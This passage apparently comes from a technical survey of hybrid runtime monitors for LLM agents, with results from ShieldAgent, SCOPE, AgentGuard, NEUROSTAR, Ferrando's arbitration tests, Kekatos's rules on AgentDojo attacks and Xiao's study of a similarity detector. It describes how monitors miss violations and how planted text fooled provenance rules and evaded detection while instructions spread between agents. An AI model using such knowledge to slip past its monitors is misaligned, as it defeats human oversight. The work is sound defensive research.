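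For conditions that last, the monitor can be set to act only when a predicate is true in at least $k$ of the last $m$ events. If the rule requires two of the last three, and false detections occur independently at 1 percent of events, a false alarm requires two false detections no more than two events apart. A run of 100 events contains 197 such pairs, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the monitor fires on at most 2 percent of harmless runs, compared with 63 percent when it acts on a single detection. Waiting for the second detection delays the response by at least one event. In the gripper example, the monitor would have waited for a fifth image before reporting the grasp. In the car simulation, where a step lasts a twentieth of a second, one extra frame would hardly matter.

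Confirmation helps less if errors last as long as the condition does. Glare that persists for ten frames defeats a two-out-of-three rule, and a longer window adds delay. Confirmation also doesn't work for a single payment, because the monitor sees it only once and the money has gone by the next event. The monitor can hold the call and consult another judge, but that judge may make the same mistake.

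Permissions should therefore come from trusted records wherever possible, as in the stricter payee rule of Kekatos and colleagues. With the line they planted, the simpler rule accepted the payee in 94 percent of the 403 successful banking attacks it had previously flagged. The corresponding rule for email recipients failed in 99 percent of 203 cases. The line never defeated the stricter rules, and neither detection nor the false alarm rate changed. An attacker who controls the bank's lookup tool could still defeat the stricter payee rule.

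Users sometimes give permission only in conversation. Kekatos and colleagues also examined τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which the agent must get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 1,039 of 1,980 recorded conversations, the user gave explicit permission before such a change, but none of the benchmark's 26 tools recorded it. A learned predicate can classify "yes, go ahead" as permission, but the software should verify that the message came from the user and link the permission to the exact payee and amount the agent proposed. A confirmation button that writes an approval to the log would make the learned predicate unnecessary.

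## Ways of combining rules and learned models in one monitor

The simplest hybrid monitor uses a model to check individual conditions and explicit rules to combine the answers into a verdict. A model can also give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, run as a second monitor beside the rules, forecast the agent's next steps, or draft the rules before the agent starts. How the model and rules are combined determines how much damage the model's errors can do and which of the rule engine's guarantees still hold.

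### Learned predicates under explicit rules

*ShieldAgent* (2025) presents a monitor that checks each action of an agent against written safety policies. It extracts predicates about the action from the agent's output and retrieves the rules that apply to that action. After assigning each predicate a value, it generates code to check each rule and explains any violation. A final probabilistic step turns the results into a decision. The formal check relies on the assigned predicate values and covers only the retrieved rules. If retrieval misses the rule about outside recipients, the check can't detect a violation of that rule.

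*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) moves most of the work to a compilation phase before deployment, which turns a prose policy into a Python program with three kinds of parts. Predicates are narrow questions that a small language model answers. Extractors are ordinary functions that pick out a value or a passage. The remaining code controls which questions the model answers about which passages and computes the verdict from the answers.

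One test policy requires a customer support agent to escalate a conversation when the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. A turn that adds new information doesn't count. A model that reads the whole conversation at once has to compare every turn with the earlier ones and also keep count. A program can instead ask the model one question about each turn and count the answers in Python. The count is then exact, although individual answers may be wrong.

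Compilation is a search that repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current program on a pool of labelled examples. The first program has a single predicate, which is the entire policy, and the first pool contains only examples that people labelled.
2. For each wrong verdict, work backwards through the recorded answers to find the ones that would have had to differ. The fault lies either in the wording of a predicate or in the code.
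3. Revise the program by rewording, splitting or adding predicates, or by rewriting the code. Every revision must rest on a clause of the policy, because a revision based on a phrase in one example would fit only the pool.
4. Search for counterexamples, meaning inputs on which the program and the policy disagree. One search looks at the whole program for clauses it omits or combines wrongly. Another takes one predicate at a time and looks for texts on which its wording departs from its clause.
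5. Have a "teacher" model label each new example from the full policy, without access to the label its generator intended. The example joins the pool only if the two labels agree.

The search ends after eight rounds or when the program reaches 98 percent accuracy on the pool. It returns the program that scored highest on the examples labelled by people. Claude Opus 4.8 does all the revising, attacking and labelling, but a small model answers the predicates even during the search. A question too hard for the small model therefore lowers the score, and the search tends to split that question. Programs for weaker models end up with more predicates.

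Mazza and Levi tested the method on four tasks. Besides escalation, these were auditing an automated critic of fitness messages, checking a research plan at the end of a long agent trace, and identifying which tiles on a financial dashboard a user means. The table gives accuracy on unseen examples (for the tiles, the average overlap with the correct set). The first four rows use the same small model, gpt-5.4-nano:

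| Method | Critic audit | Escalation | Plan | Tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in one prompt | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Better of two prompt optimisers | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| AFlow, a search over programs of model calls | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| SCOPE | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| gpt-5.5 with high reasoning effort, one prompt | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

With three small models, SCOPE had the best or joint best result in 10 of 12 comparisons. The counterexamples raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on three tasks and did not change it on escalation. Decomposition isn't always useful, though. On the critic audit with the strongest of the three models, the search returned a program with only one predicate.

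A program compiled for one small model can also run on another. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answering the predicates, the four compiled programs averaged 0.86, compared with about 0.89 for gpt-5.5 and 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both read the full policy. The gap was larger on the critic audit, where DeepSeek scored 0.78 and gpt-5.5 scored 0.94. But the compiled programs were more consistent. Over five runs of the tile task, the verdict changed at least once on 5 to 7 percent of examples with DeepSeek and a large Qwen model, compared with 37 percent for gpt-5.5 and 26 percent for Gemini.

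Given the same predicate answers, a compiled program always computes the same verdict, and an engineer can trace that verdict to the answers behind it. But the program is not guaranteed to match the policy. The teacher is a language model, and if it misreads a clause, its labels pass the error on to the program. Mazza and Levi call verifying such programs an open problem. There is also no general method for determining in advance how much arbitrary Python code needs to remember or whether it can ever reach a verdict, whereas a temporal-logic engine can determine both for its rules. It is also unclear how well SCOPE would work as a gate, because the tests used recorded inputs and accuracy combines missed violations and false alarms into one number.

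A monitor can check some of a model's answers before using them. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to couple language models with rules, describes a check in which the model copies out the passage that supports each statement. A text search then checks whether the passage occurs in the document, and a rule rejects any statement whose quotation is not found there.

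The test covered 100 agreements made up of 376 documents. A model working alone at low effort correctly answered questions about single decisions, but of the 6 questions that required a complete list, it got none exactly right. When the model read the documents and rules compiled the lists, the hybrid answered all 10 questions correctly. Reading the documents cost 43.6 cents once, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so the hybrid is cheaper from the 37th question on if rule queries cost nothing.

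The quotation check can reject correct values when a model doesn't quote exactly. This happened often with an open model of 8 billion parameters, and the hybrid got 45 percent right, compared with 60 percent for the model alone. The check can also accept a false value when the quotation is genuine. For example, a model that wrongly reports a change of bank details can pass by quoting "changed our bank details" from the sentence "We have not changed our bank details".

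### Earlier tests on sound and movement

Before language models, researchers studied the same division of labour in event detection. Roig Vilamala, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Complex Event Processing*, cut city sounds into one-second pieces and looked for patterns such as two sirens within a few seconds. The training labels marked when a pattern started or ended, but not the individual sounds. In the hybrid system, a neural network classified each second and hand-written logic defined the pattern, while a purely neural system had to learn both the sounds and the pattern from the same labels.

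With a two-second window, the hybrid classified 52 percent of patterns correctly, compared with 18 percent for the neural system. On single sounds, the hybrid scored 64 percent and the neural system 7 percent, while guessing among the ten classes would give 10 percent. The rules thus helped the hybrid's network learn sounds it had no labels for. However, the neural system was a weak baseline because it was a plain feedforward network trained on little data.

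Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues (2021) found in *Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* that accuracy fell from 0.87 with a two-second window to 0.64 with a five-second window, because a longer window contains more sounds that the network can misclassify. Replacing 20 percent of the training labels with random ones made little difference, but at 40 percent some training runs failed.

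Han and Srivastava (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Neural and Neuro-symbolic Approaches*, compared a hybrid system with stronger neural baselines. They combined household sound recordings with smartwatch movement data into simulated five-minute sequences. Each system had to detect someone leaving the toilet without washing their hands, eating without having washed them in the past two minutes, or brushing their teeth for less than two minutes. In the hybrid, a network classified each five-second piece as one of nine actions, with 91 percent accuracy, and a finite-state machine (an automaton like those in temporal-logic monitors) applied the rule. The baselines were several networks that learned to detect the events directly from 10,000 labelled sequences.

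The hybrid reached an average F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.46 for the best purely neural system. Without the easy class "nothing happened", the scores were 0.83 and 0.30. The experiment favoured the hybrid in two ways. The correct labels came from the same state machines applied to the true actions, so the hybrid's rules were right by construction and only the classifier could cause errors. The scoring also required an alarm in exactly the right five seconds, and the networks often recognised an event but kept firing for several steps, which lowered their precision.

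The hybrid nevertheless missed 72 percent of the toilet events, a failure that an average over several rules can hide. Han and Srivastava suggest that a single misclassified action, such as washing or walking, may be enough to make the rule for these events fail.

Work on language models has since reproduced the main result. Alamdari and colleagues, for instance, found that small models labelling events for a temporal-logic engine could match frontier models judging whole logs. Training in the audio systems adjusted a network's weights to suit fixed rules, whereas SCOPE leaves the small model unchanged and adjusts the questions and the code.

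### Probabilities in place of thresholds

Suppose a rule forbids sending personal data to outsiders. A classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that an email contains personal data, and another gives 0.6 that the recipient is an outsider. If a monitor applies a threshold of 0.5 to each condition, it treats both as true and reports a violation without any sign of doubt. If the two conditions are independent, the probability that both hold is only

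$$0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$$

The loss of information grows with the number of conditions. If three independent conditions each have a probability of 0.6, each one passes the threshold, but the probability that all three hold is about 0.22.

ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language, keeps the probabilities until the end. The program for this rule has two uncertain facts and one ordinary rule:

```
0.9::personal_data.
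0.6::outsider.
leak :- personal_data, outsider.
```

The probability of `leak` is the total probability of all combinations of facts in which the rule makes it true. DeepProbLog, the extension used for the audio experiments, takes the probabilities from a neural network. It converts the rules into an arithmetic circuit, an expression of additions and multiplications. This expression has a derivative, so training can calculate how each of the network's outputs contributed to a wrong final answer. This let the audio network learn individual sounds from labels on patterns alone.

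The monitor still needs a threshold to decide whether to block, but only one, and the operator can set it by judging how much worse a leak is than an unnecessary block. If a leak is nine times as bad, blocking is the better choice whenever the probability of a leak exceeds 10 percent.

*Dependence* is the first difficulty. Multiplication is correct only if the conditions are independent, and personal data may well be more common in emails to colleagues. If conditions with probabilities $p$ and $q$ can depend on each other in any way, then

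$$\max(0,\,p+q-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both}) \;\le\; \min(p,q)$$

For 0.9 and 0.6, this gives a range from 0.5 to 0.6, which is narrow enough to ignore. Over a long run, the range can be very wide, because a classifier's errors tend to occur together. If each of 20 messages has a 5 percent probability of being an approval, independence gives a 64 percent probability of at least one. If all the doubt comes from a signature repeated in every message, the probability stays at 5 percent. A monitor that assumes independence would then rate approval as likely, whereas thresholding each message at 0.5 would give the right answer. An engineer who knows about the signature can add it to the program as a separate fact, but this does not account for unknown common causes.

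The second difficulty is *calibration*. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 90 percent of the emails it scores at 0.9 contain personal data. Suppose the true shares are 70 percent for emails scored at 0.9 and 50 percent for recipients scored at 0.6. The probability of a leak is then 0.35 instead of the computed 0.54, even if the logic is correct. The last layer of a typical classifier makes the probabilities of all classes add up to one, but this doesn't calibrate them. An operator can test calibration by grouping past predictions by score and counting how many in each group were right, but like a conformal threshold, the result holds only for inputs like those in the sample.

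The computed probability is therefore guaranteed to be exact only if the input probabilities are right and the program describes their dependence correctly. The same condition applies to ShieldAgent's last step, which Mazza and Levi describe as a probabilistic circuit over predicates of the agent's trajectory. Exact calculation also takes time. Roig Vilamala and colleagues report that their system trains and runs more slowly than a purely neural one, mainly because it has to build the arithmetic circuit.

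### Separate monitors with a common decision

Rules and learned models can run as separate monitors, with an *arbitration policy* that combines their verdicts into one decision. Ferrando tested this with the agent that responds to computer incidents. One monitor, which used the temporal engine Reelay, allowed a repair only if there had been an approval within the previous six steps and a checkpoint within the previous three. It also rejected reports labelled as containing a secret. The other monitor checked only reports, comparing the destination with a list of approved addresses and searching the text for the string `INTERNAL_API_KEY=`. The arbitration policy blocked a request if either monitor rejected it.

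Ferrando ran seven scripted sequences with 34 tool decisions, of which 6 were unsafe:

| Unsafe request | Temporal monitor | Report monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Repair without approval | blocks | allows |
| Repair with an expired approval | blocks | allows |
| Report to an address that is not on the list | allows | blocks |
| Report containing a secret (in two sequences) | blocks | blocks |
| Report containing a secret but labelled as harmless | allows | blocks |

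All six requests went through without monitors, two with either monitor alone, and none with both. No configuration blocked any of the 28 safe requests. The monitors complement each other because the report monitor has no record of approvals, and the temporal monitor receives a label instead of the report's text.

These numbers don't estimate how well the combination would work in practice. Ferrando wrote the sequences to test the requirements that the two monitors enforce, and both monitors would have missed a secret in any other format. Neither monitor contains a learned model, and scripts chose the actions. In four additional runs, a small language model chose the actions and the temporal monitor gave the intended verdicts, but four runs are too few to estimate reliably how often it would do so.

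The experiment does show that when the arbitration policy lets a single rejection block a payment, adding a language model doesn't weaken an exact monitor's guarantee. For example, if an exact monitor for the payee rule runs beside a language model that looks for suspicious payments, the model can block additional payments but can't release one that the payee rule forbids. This guarantee would no longer hold if the model's approval could overrule a rejection. Handschuh and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, called Fail-Safe Union, in which a model's verdict can only make the result stricter and a missing verdict counts as a reason for caution.

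As with a second judge, this usually causes more unnecessary blocking. Requiring several rejections would reduce it, but then one monitor's miss can cancel another's correct rejection. Ferrando's system also offers policies based on unanimity or priority.

Separate monitors are easier to replace than parts of a single calculation. Ferrando's system translates every monitor's verdicts into a common vocabulary of permit, reject, inconclusive and error. Ferrando proves that replacing a monitor leaves a decision unchanged if the translated verdict and the control data, such as the monitor's priority and whether it met its deadline, stay the same. An operator could replay recorded events through a new classifier and compare the results. A replacement that returns the same verdicts can still change decisions if it sometimes misses its deadline. To test the temporal monitor, Ferrando compared it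 with an independently written version on all 1,554 sequences of up to four events drawn from six event types, and found no disagreement.

### Forecasts from a learned model of the agent

The rules considered so far detect a violation when it happens or when the agent requests it. A monitor that can forecast violations might intervene sooner. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, builds forecasts from a *Markov decision process*, a model made up of states, actions and probabilities. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the model gives the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that the next state is $s'$. AgentGuard learns these probabilities by counting transitions while the agent works:

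$$P(s' \mid s,a) \approx \frac{\text{times } a \text{ led from } s \text{ to } s'}{\text{times the agent chose } a \text{ in } s}$$

A developer defines the states and actions by hand and adds a function call that logs each transition. A background process updates the counts and regularly passes the model to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. Storm computes quantities such as the highest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state. If $h(s)$ is that probability from state $s$, then $h$ is 1 in unsafe states, 0 in states where the task has ended safely, and otherwise

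$$h(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s')$$

Take a payment agent with one possible action in each state. From routine work, it finishes safely 80 percent of the time and reads a stranger's text 20 percent of the time. After reading such a text, it pays a stranger in 10 percent of cases, returns to routine work in 60 percent and finishes safely in 30 percent. Writing $r$ for the risk during routine work and $u$ for the risk after reading the text gives

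$$r = 0.2\,u, \qquad u = 0.1 + 0.6\,r$$

The solution is $u \approx 0.11$ and $r \approx 0.02$. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 10 percent would fire as soon as the agent read the text, before it requested any payment. But even if the model is perfect, 89 percent of such runs would have ended safely anyway, so this early warning is better suited to starting closer checks than to stopping the agent.

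In the example, once the agent returns to routine work, the model wrongly treats it like an agent that has never read the untrusted text, although the planted instruction is still in the agent's memory. This violates a Markov decision process's assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to the next step. A developer could split routine work into two states, before and after exposure to untrusted text, but each added distinction multiplies the number of states and leaves less data for each state.

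Probabilities estimated from counts are also unreliable for rare events. If 300 visits to a state have never led to harm, the estimated probability is zero, but a true probability of 1 percent would produce the same record about 5 percent of the time. Because the counts describe past behaviour, a new kind of attack or an update to the language model can make them useless until enough new data arrives.

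The "max" in the equation gives the risk under the choices most likely to lead to harm, so it's a cautious estimate of danger. Koohestani also uses a maximum to predict success, but that estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the agent always chooses the action most likely to succeed. An agent that often chooses worse actions will succeed less often than predicted.

Koohestani demonstrates AgentGuard on RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs. After forming a hypothesis, for example, RepairAgent searches the code 75 percent of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25 percent. The monitor can estimate how many steps remain and stop a run that seems stuck. Koohestani presents this as a proof of concept and reports no detection rate, benign firing rate or comparison of forecasts with outcomes.

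ProbGuard is another system of this type. According to Ferrando, it learns a probabilistic model of an agent's execution and intervenes when the model predicts a safety risk. In any such system, the model checker's answer is exact for the learned model, but its accuracy for the agent is limited by the model's states and the counts used to estimate its probabilities.

### Rules drafted from policy text

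Organisations usually write their policies in prose. A language model can translate these into rules before the monitor runs, and an ordinary engine then computes every verdict. The engine's guarantees apply in full to the rules as drafted, but the translation may be wrong. For example, "The user must approve before the agent pays" could mean that one approval covers all later payments, or that each payment needs a new one. A syntax check would accept either version because both are valid formulas.

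Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, find such differences by comparing automata. They have two language models, each at two settings, draft a formula for the same text, and they convert each draft into an automaton. Standard operations on automata then produce short traces that one draft accepts and the others reject, or the reverse. For the approval sentence, such a trace could be

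$$\text{approve},\ \text{pay},\ \text{pay}$$

The first reading accepts the trace and the second rejects it. A language model then judges whether the original text allows the trace, which is easier than writing a formula. The drafting models use the answers to revise their formulas. The process stops when the drafts agree, or when at least three need few corrections and the most central of those is close to another.

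The method can find an error only if the drafts differ on it. If all four drafts contain the same mistake, there is no trace to judge and the process ends immediately. Saha and colleagues accept this risk because the models in their tests were all correct much more often than they were all wrong.

They measured accuracy as the share of formulas equivalent to a reference formula. Before doing so, they cleaned up the benchmarks and found that in one of them, 76 percent of the test items also appeared in the training data. They also created stricter versions of two collections by removing sentences whose timing was ambiguous. "First go to A, then proceed to B", for example, may or may not forbid visiting B before A. The table gives accuracy in percent:

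| Collection | Single model with five examples | NEUROSTAR |
|---|---|---|
| ConfoNL | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| SynthNL | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| SpecNL | 87.5 | 92.9 |
| LangNL | 89.7 | 94.1 |
| ConfoNL without ambiguous sentences | 93.4 | 96.4 |
| SynthNL without ambiguous sentences | 97.4 | 100.0 |

Comparing automata improved most results by a few points. Removing ambiguous sentences had a larger effect, so many of the apparent translation errors were disagreements about what a sentence meant. Better models can't fully resolve these disagreements, because someone has to decide what the policy should require.

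Real policies are also longer than the ConfoNL sentences, which average 9 words. The 108 sections of Virginia's driving law that Saha and colleagues translated average 273 words and refer to one another. The first drafts agreed in meaning for 86.7 percent of the ConfoNL sentences but only 25.0 percent of the legal sections. After revision, the process settled on formulas for 107 sections, including one formula that no trace could violate.

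No reference formulas exist for these laws, so people checked the other 106. For each formula, they examined one of the shortest traces that violated it and judged whether the trace also broke the law. In 89 cases, or 84 percent, a majority agreed that it did. The raters were told to say yes only when they were sure, so some of the 17 failures may be correct formulas. A wrong formula can also pass, because the test checks whether a formula forbids legal behaviour but not whether it allows illegal behaviour. For example, a formula that forbids only one of the ten things a section prohibits would pass.

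One translation shows why a rule for monitoring needs a separate review. The law requires a driver to act "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit", but the formula says only that the driver must eventually act. The formula has no bad prefixes, so a live monitor can't report a driver who is waiting too long. Saha and colleagues present the translation as a strength. It may summarize the order of events fairly, but a monitor would need a deadline or a predicate for when conditions permit the action. Predicates are another source of error in this study. The formulas draw their terms from a list of 352 predicates that a language model also drafted, and each predicate still needs a detector.

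Test cases are another way to check a draft rule. Handschuh and colleagues had a model translate "a claim above 500 francs needs a receipt" into a rule. A checker confirmed that the draft used only permitted terms, then ran it on six cases that the model hadn't received. In all five trials, the model produced a rule that passed all six cases, though in two it first had to correct a syntax error. However, an incorrect rule for claims of "at least 500" francs will also pass if no case involves a claim of exactly 500. Handschuh and colleagues therefore have a person decide whether to adopt a rule.

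The wording of the checker's error messages strongly affected whether the model could repair its draft. The model succeeded at the first request in 5 of 10 trials when the message was "expected ';'" and in all 10 when the message named the correction. Across 12 policies, messages that named the correction raised the number of successful repairs within two attempts from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15. In another test, which compared automatic checks with reviews by language models, the automatic checks found every structural fault that the researchers had planted. In collections of 64 rules, the language models noticed a rule that could never apply in only 2 or 3 of 10 cases. A program should therefore check for structural faults, which leaves people more time to consider what the rules mean.

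### Rules encoded in a neural network

Older research put the rule engine inside a neural network. *Neural-Symbolic Monitoring and Adaptation* (Perotti, d'Avila Garcez and Boella, 2015) describes RuleRunner, which builds a small network for each operator in a temporal-logic formula. The network for "or" reproduces a truth table with the values true, false and undecided. It has input neurons for the possible values of the two operands, a hidden neuron for each cell of the table and output neurons for the result. Connections between the small networks pass values up the formula, and the top network produces the verdict. The calculation can run in parallel on a graphics processor.

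Before training, the network computes exactly what the symbolic monitor would, because the method for setting its weights guarantees that each neuron fires under the right conditions. The conversion is meant to let training change the rule. In one example, a rule forbids a user to log in twice without logging out in between, but a security manager considers the alarms from one laboratory's network harmless. The manager marks those traces as acceptable, and training should add an exception for that laboratory. Perotti and colleagues train only small parts of the network, so that the result stays close to the original formula and can still be read as logic. Without such limits, the network can fit more examples but may no longer correspond to any rule that a person could check.

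Neuroplex, a later system for event detection, trains an ordinary network to imitate the rules from examples. Roig Vilamala and colleagues object that a user can't be sure the network will follow the rules in situations missing from its training data. Testing every situation would remove this doubt, but there are soon too many to test. Changing a rule also requires retraining the network, whereas in a symbolic monitor it requires only editing a line.

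## What hybrid monitors detect and what they miss

A monitor detects a violation only if it receives the event, a rule forbids what happened, the predicates in that rule take their correct values, and the history that the rule uses is accurate. *Coverage* is the share of relevant violations that a monitor can detect as deployed, so it depends on all four conditions.

The monitor could miss the attack on the banking run in four corresponding ways. If the log omits `send_money`, the monitor has no payment to check. If the operator wrote rules about payments but none about standing orders, the attacker can redirect a standing order. If the software classifies `send_money` as a harmless tool, the monitor never applies the payee rule to it. And if the monitor treats a line in the attacker's email as a lookup result, it applies the rule correctly to a false history and allows the theft.

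For a randomly chosen violation, let $O$ mean that the monitor receives the event, $R$ that a rule forbids it, $L$ that the predicates have their correct values and $H$ that the recorded history is true. Then

$$\text{coverage} = P(O)\;P(R\mid O)\;P(L\mid O,R)\;P(H\mid O,R,L)$$

If each of the four factors is 90 percent, coverage is 66 percent. Replacing the model that evaluates the predicates with one that is right 99 percent of the time raises coverage only to 72 percent, because the other three factors are still 90 percent.

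The monitor's position in the software limits what it can check. An event may also lack a detail that the rule needs, as with the missing incident identifiers in Ferrando's experiment.

### Five general rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues measured how well five general rules detect attacks that other researchers had recorded. They replayed the recordings through MonPoly without running an agent. Each rule covers one class of action from their keyword typing (deletions, disabled protections, payments, exports, and changes to devices or settings) and forbids actions in that class unless an approval came earlier in the run.

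They chose the classes by what the actions do, without tailoring them to any benchmark's tools. Before measuring outcomes, they settled on the keywords that assign tools to classes, although they later corrected matching errors such as the "ack" bug.

| Collection | Violating runs | Detection rate | Harmless runs | Benign firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,931 | 70.1% | 123 | 29.3% |
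| STAC | 483 | 71.8% | none | |
| R-Judge | 301 | 23.6% | 270 | 16.3% |

The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o without any defence. Attackers planted instructions in 6,680 of its runs and succeeded in 1,931. The benign firing rate is based on only 123 harmless runs, so its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 22.0 to 37.8 percent. Across the 22 models in AgentDojo's recordings, detection ranged from 48.4 to 91.7 percent and benign firing from 16.7 to 34.8 percent.

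These rates are too poor for automatic blocking. If 1 run in 100 contains a successful attack, only about 1 alarm in 42 is correct. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the general rules to choose which runs a person should review.

All 136 STAC chains that the rules missed end in an action outside the five classes, such as editing a spam rule, changing a calendar or appending text to a document. With the hand-made tool labels, the rules caught only about six more chains, which raised detection to 73.1 percent. Most of the missed chains therefore needed new rules rather than better predicates for the existing ones. An operator could add a rule for each missing class, but each new rule would add false alarms because ordinary work also involves actions such as changing calendars.

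In R-Judge, by contrast, most unsafe records are harmful because of what a text says, for instance when an agent reveals private information, spreads misinformation or gives dangerous advice. The rules fired on unsafe records only 1.4 times as often as on safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues argue that rules about single calls would do no better, because the calls contain no sign of the harm.

AgentDojo's four task areas show how detection and false alarms rise together:

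| Task area | Detection rate | Benign firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, both attackers and most users want the agent to move money, so the rules catch nearly every attack but also fire on most legitimate tasks. Travel tasks involve few payments or exports, so the rules rarely fire, with or without an attack.

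### Missing approvals and timestamps

The five rules are meant to allow an action that someone has approved. But none of the 6,899 AgentDojo recordings for GPT-4o contains an approval event, so the condition "no earlier approval" is always true and each rule fires on every action in its class. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of forbidden keywords would give the same verdicts. The 70.1 percent therefore measures only how well the keywords identify risky actions, not whether the temporal part of the rules helps.

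Better logging alone wouldn't fix this, because the user can only approve an action if they have a chance to reply after the agent proposes it. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone. STAC conversations average 2.6 user messages, but the attacks insert the harmful step without asking the user. τ-bench conversations average 7.1 user messages, and over half contain an approval before a change. However, τ-bench has no attack labels, so nobody can use it to measure detection. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining τ-bench's style of conversation with AgentDojo's labelled attacks.

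Some of the 29.3 percent benign firing rate may therefore be due to the recordings. The payment rule would not fire on payments that users confirm if the software logs the confirmations. The study can't show how far the rate would fall. Detection could also fall, because the monitor might count a user's approval of one action as approval of another, harmful action.

Kekatos and colleagues had no recorded clock times for testing timing rules, so they generated 1,400 artificial traces, 200 for each of seven rules, including cases just inside and just outside a time window. MonPoly gave the correct verdict on all of them. This is good evidence that MonPoly handles time correctly, but it doesn't measure how many real violations the rules would catch, because the researchers wrote the traces for these rules. They propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event, including the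 time, the data source, an approval identifier, and the system's state before and after the action.

### Rules about where a value came from

AgentDojo records some useful history, including the results of account lookups. Kekatos and colleagues used this history to replace the general payment rule with the payee rule, and the general export rule with one that fires when an email goes to someone who hasn't appeared in the agent's contacts or calendar.

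| Task area | Rule fires on | Detection rate | Benign firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking | payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Workspace | any export of data | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace | email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

These figures are for single rules, so they aren't comparable with the figures for all five together. The 79.2 percent detection rate for payments matches the full set's benign firing rate in banking only by coincidence. If 1 banking run in 100 contains a successful attack, the payee rule raises the share of correct alarms from about 1 in 56 to 1 in 35.

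The payee rule missed 53 attacks that the general payment rule caught. Because the payee rule flags only payments to unknown accounts, the agent in those runs must have paid only accounts that had already appeared in the account data. More accurate predicates would not help the rule detect such thefts.

GPT-4o's drop in benign firing from 44.0 to 24.0 percent is based on only 25 harmless runs, of which the general rule flagged 11 and the payee rule 6. Kekatos and colleagues therefore pooled 700 harmless banking runs from many models. The payee rule removed the false alarm in 75 of them, which is evidence of an improvement. It couldn't have added any, since it fires only where the general rule does. The improvement is usually smaller than GPT-4o's 20 points, with a median of 8 points across 22 models.

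Narrowing the payment and export rules also helps less when the other three rules remain broad. With all five rules active, narrowing these two reduced benign firing across banking and workspace from 40.8 to 32.4 percent, while detection fell from 80.6 to 79.6 percent. Many harmless runs that no longer triggered the narrowed rules still triggered another one.

The history that a monitor relies on can be false. Planted text reversed 94 to 99 percent of the alerts from the simpler provenance rules and none from the stricter, lookup-bound ones. Without the planted text, both versions performed identically, so a benchmark can distinguish them only if it includes an attacker who targets the monitor as well as the agent. In the coverage formula, the planted text reduced $P(H\mid O,R,L)$ for the simpler banking rule to about 6 percent without changing the other factors.

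### Similar text and permitted text

Rules about content need a way to recognize what a text means. One approach is to compare an agent's output with what the agent has read, on the theory that an agent under an attacker's control will repeat the attacker's instruction. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tests this approach on agents that pass emails to one another.

In the experiment, an email agent receives ten records, one of which contains a planted instruction to add seven to a ticket number, print the result and pass the instruction on. The agent's reply goes to a second agent with a new ticket number, and the second agent's reply goes to a third. Xiao counts the first reply as *functional* if both later agents compute the correct result for their own tickets. Since each ticket number is new, an agent can't succeed by copying an earlier result. The arithmetic is harmless,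 but an agent that performs it has followed an instruction its user never gave.

The detector was DonkeyRail, a public classifier that compares a reply with the records the agent retrieved. It combines three measures of overlap. BLEU counts shared word sequences, ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words the texts share in the same order, and METEOR also matches word stems and synonyms.

Xiao tested 72 versions of the instruction on the model gpt-6-luna, and 19 of the first replies were functional. At its default threshold, DonkeyRail missed 8 of them. One of the missed replies got a score of 0.013, far below the threshold of 0.5, yet both later agents carried out the instruction. DonkeyRail also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies:

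| Legitimate task | Replies flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary acknowledgement | 0 of 48 |
| Paraphrase | 2 of 48 |
| Quotation | 37 of 48 |
| Reuse of a template | 31 of 48 |

In the last two tasks, the user asked the agent to copy the text. DonkeyRail flagged all 30 replies that copied it in full. Xiao drew half of the legitimate replies from these two tasks, so the overall rate of 36 percent isn't an estimate of how often DonkeyRail would flag ordinary email.

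Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem. Xiao chose one that produced no alarms on 192 other legitimate replies. On the test replies, which used new request templates and record formats, it still produced 15 false alarms and detected only 1 of the 19 functional replies. This is a failure of exchangeability, which also affects conformal thresholds.

The labels in DonkeyRail's original evaluation matched the presence of a fixed phrase, so the test didn't measure whether an instruction affected later agents. In that evaluation, a randomly chosen positive example outscored a randomly chosen negative one 99.8 percent of the time. In Xiao's main experiment, functional replies outscored legitimate ones only 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

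Xiao also argues that similarity can't settle whether an action is authorised. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a contact record and the agent's reply includes a phone number. Company policy may allow or forbid sharing that number, but the request, the record and the reply are the same either way, so a detector that reads only those texts must give the same answer in both cases and will be wrong in one. Xiao built 64 such pairs. A method without access to the policy was right in 64 of the 128 cases, and one that consulted the policy was right in all of them. These scores follow from how Xiao built the pairs, so they illustrate the argument without adding evidence for it. The argument is another instance of Ferrando's condition on what a monitor must observe.

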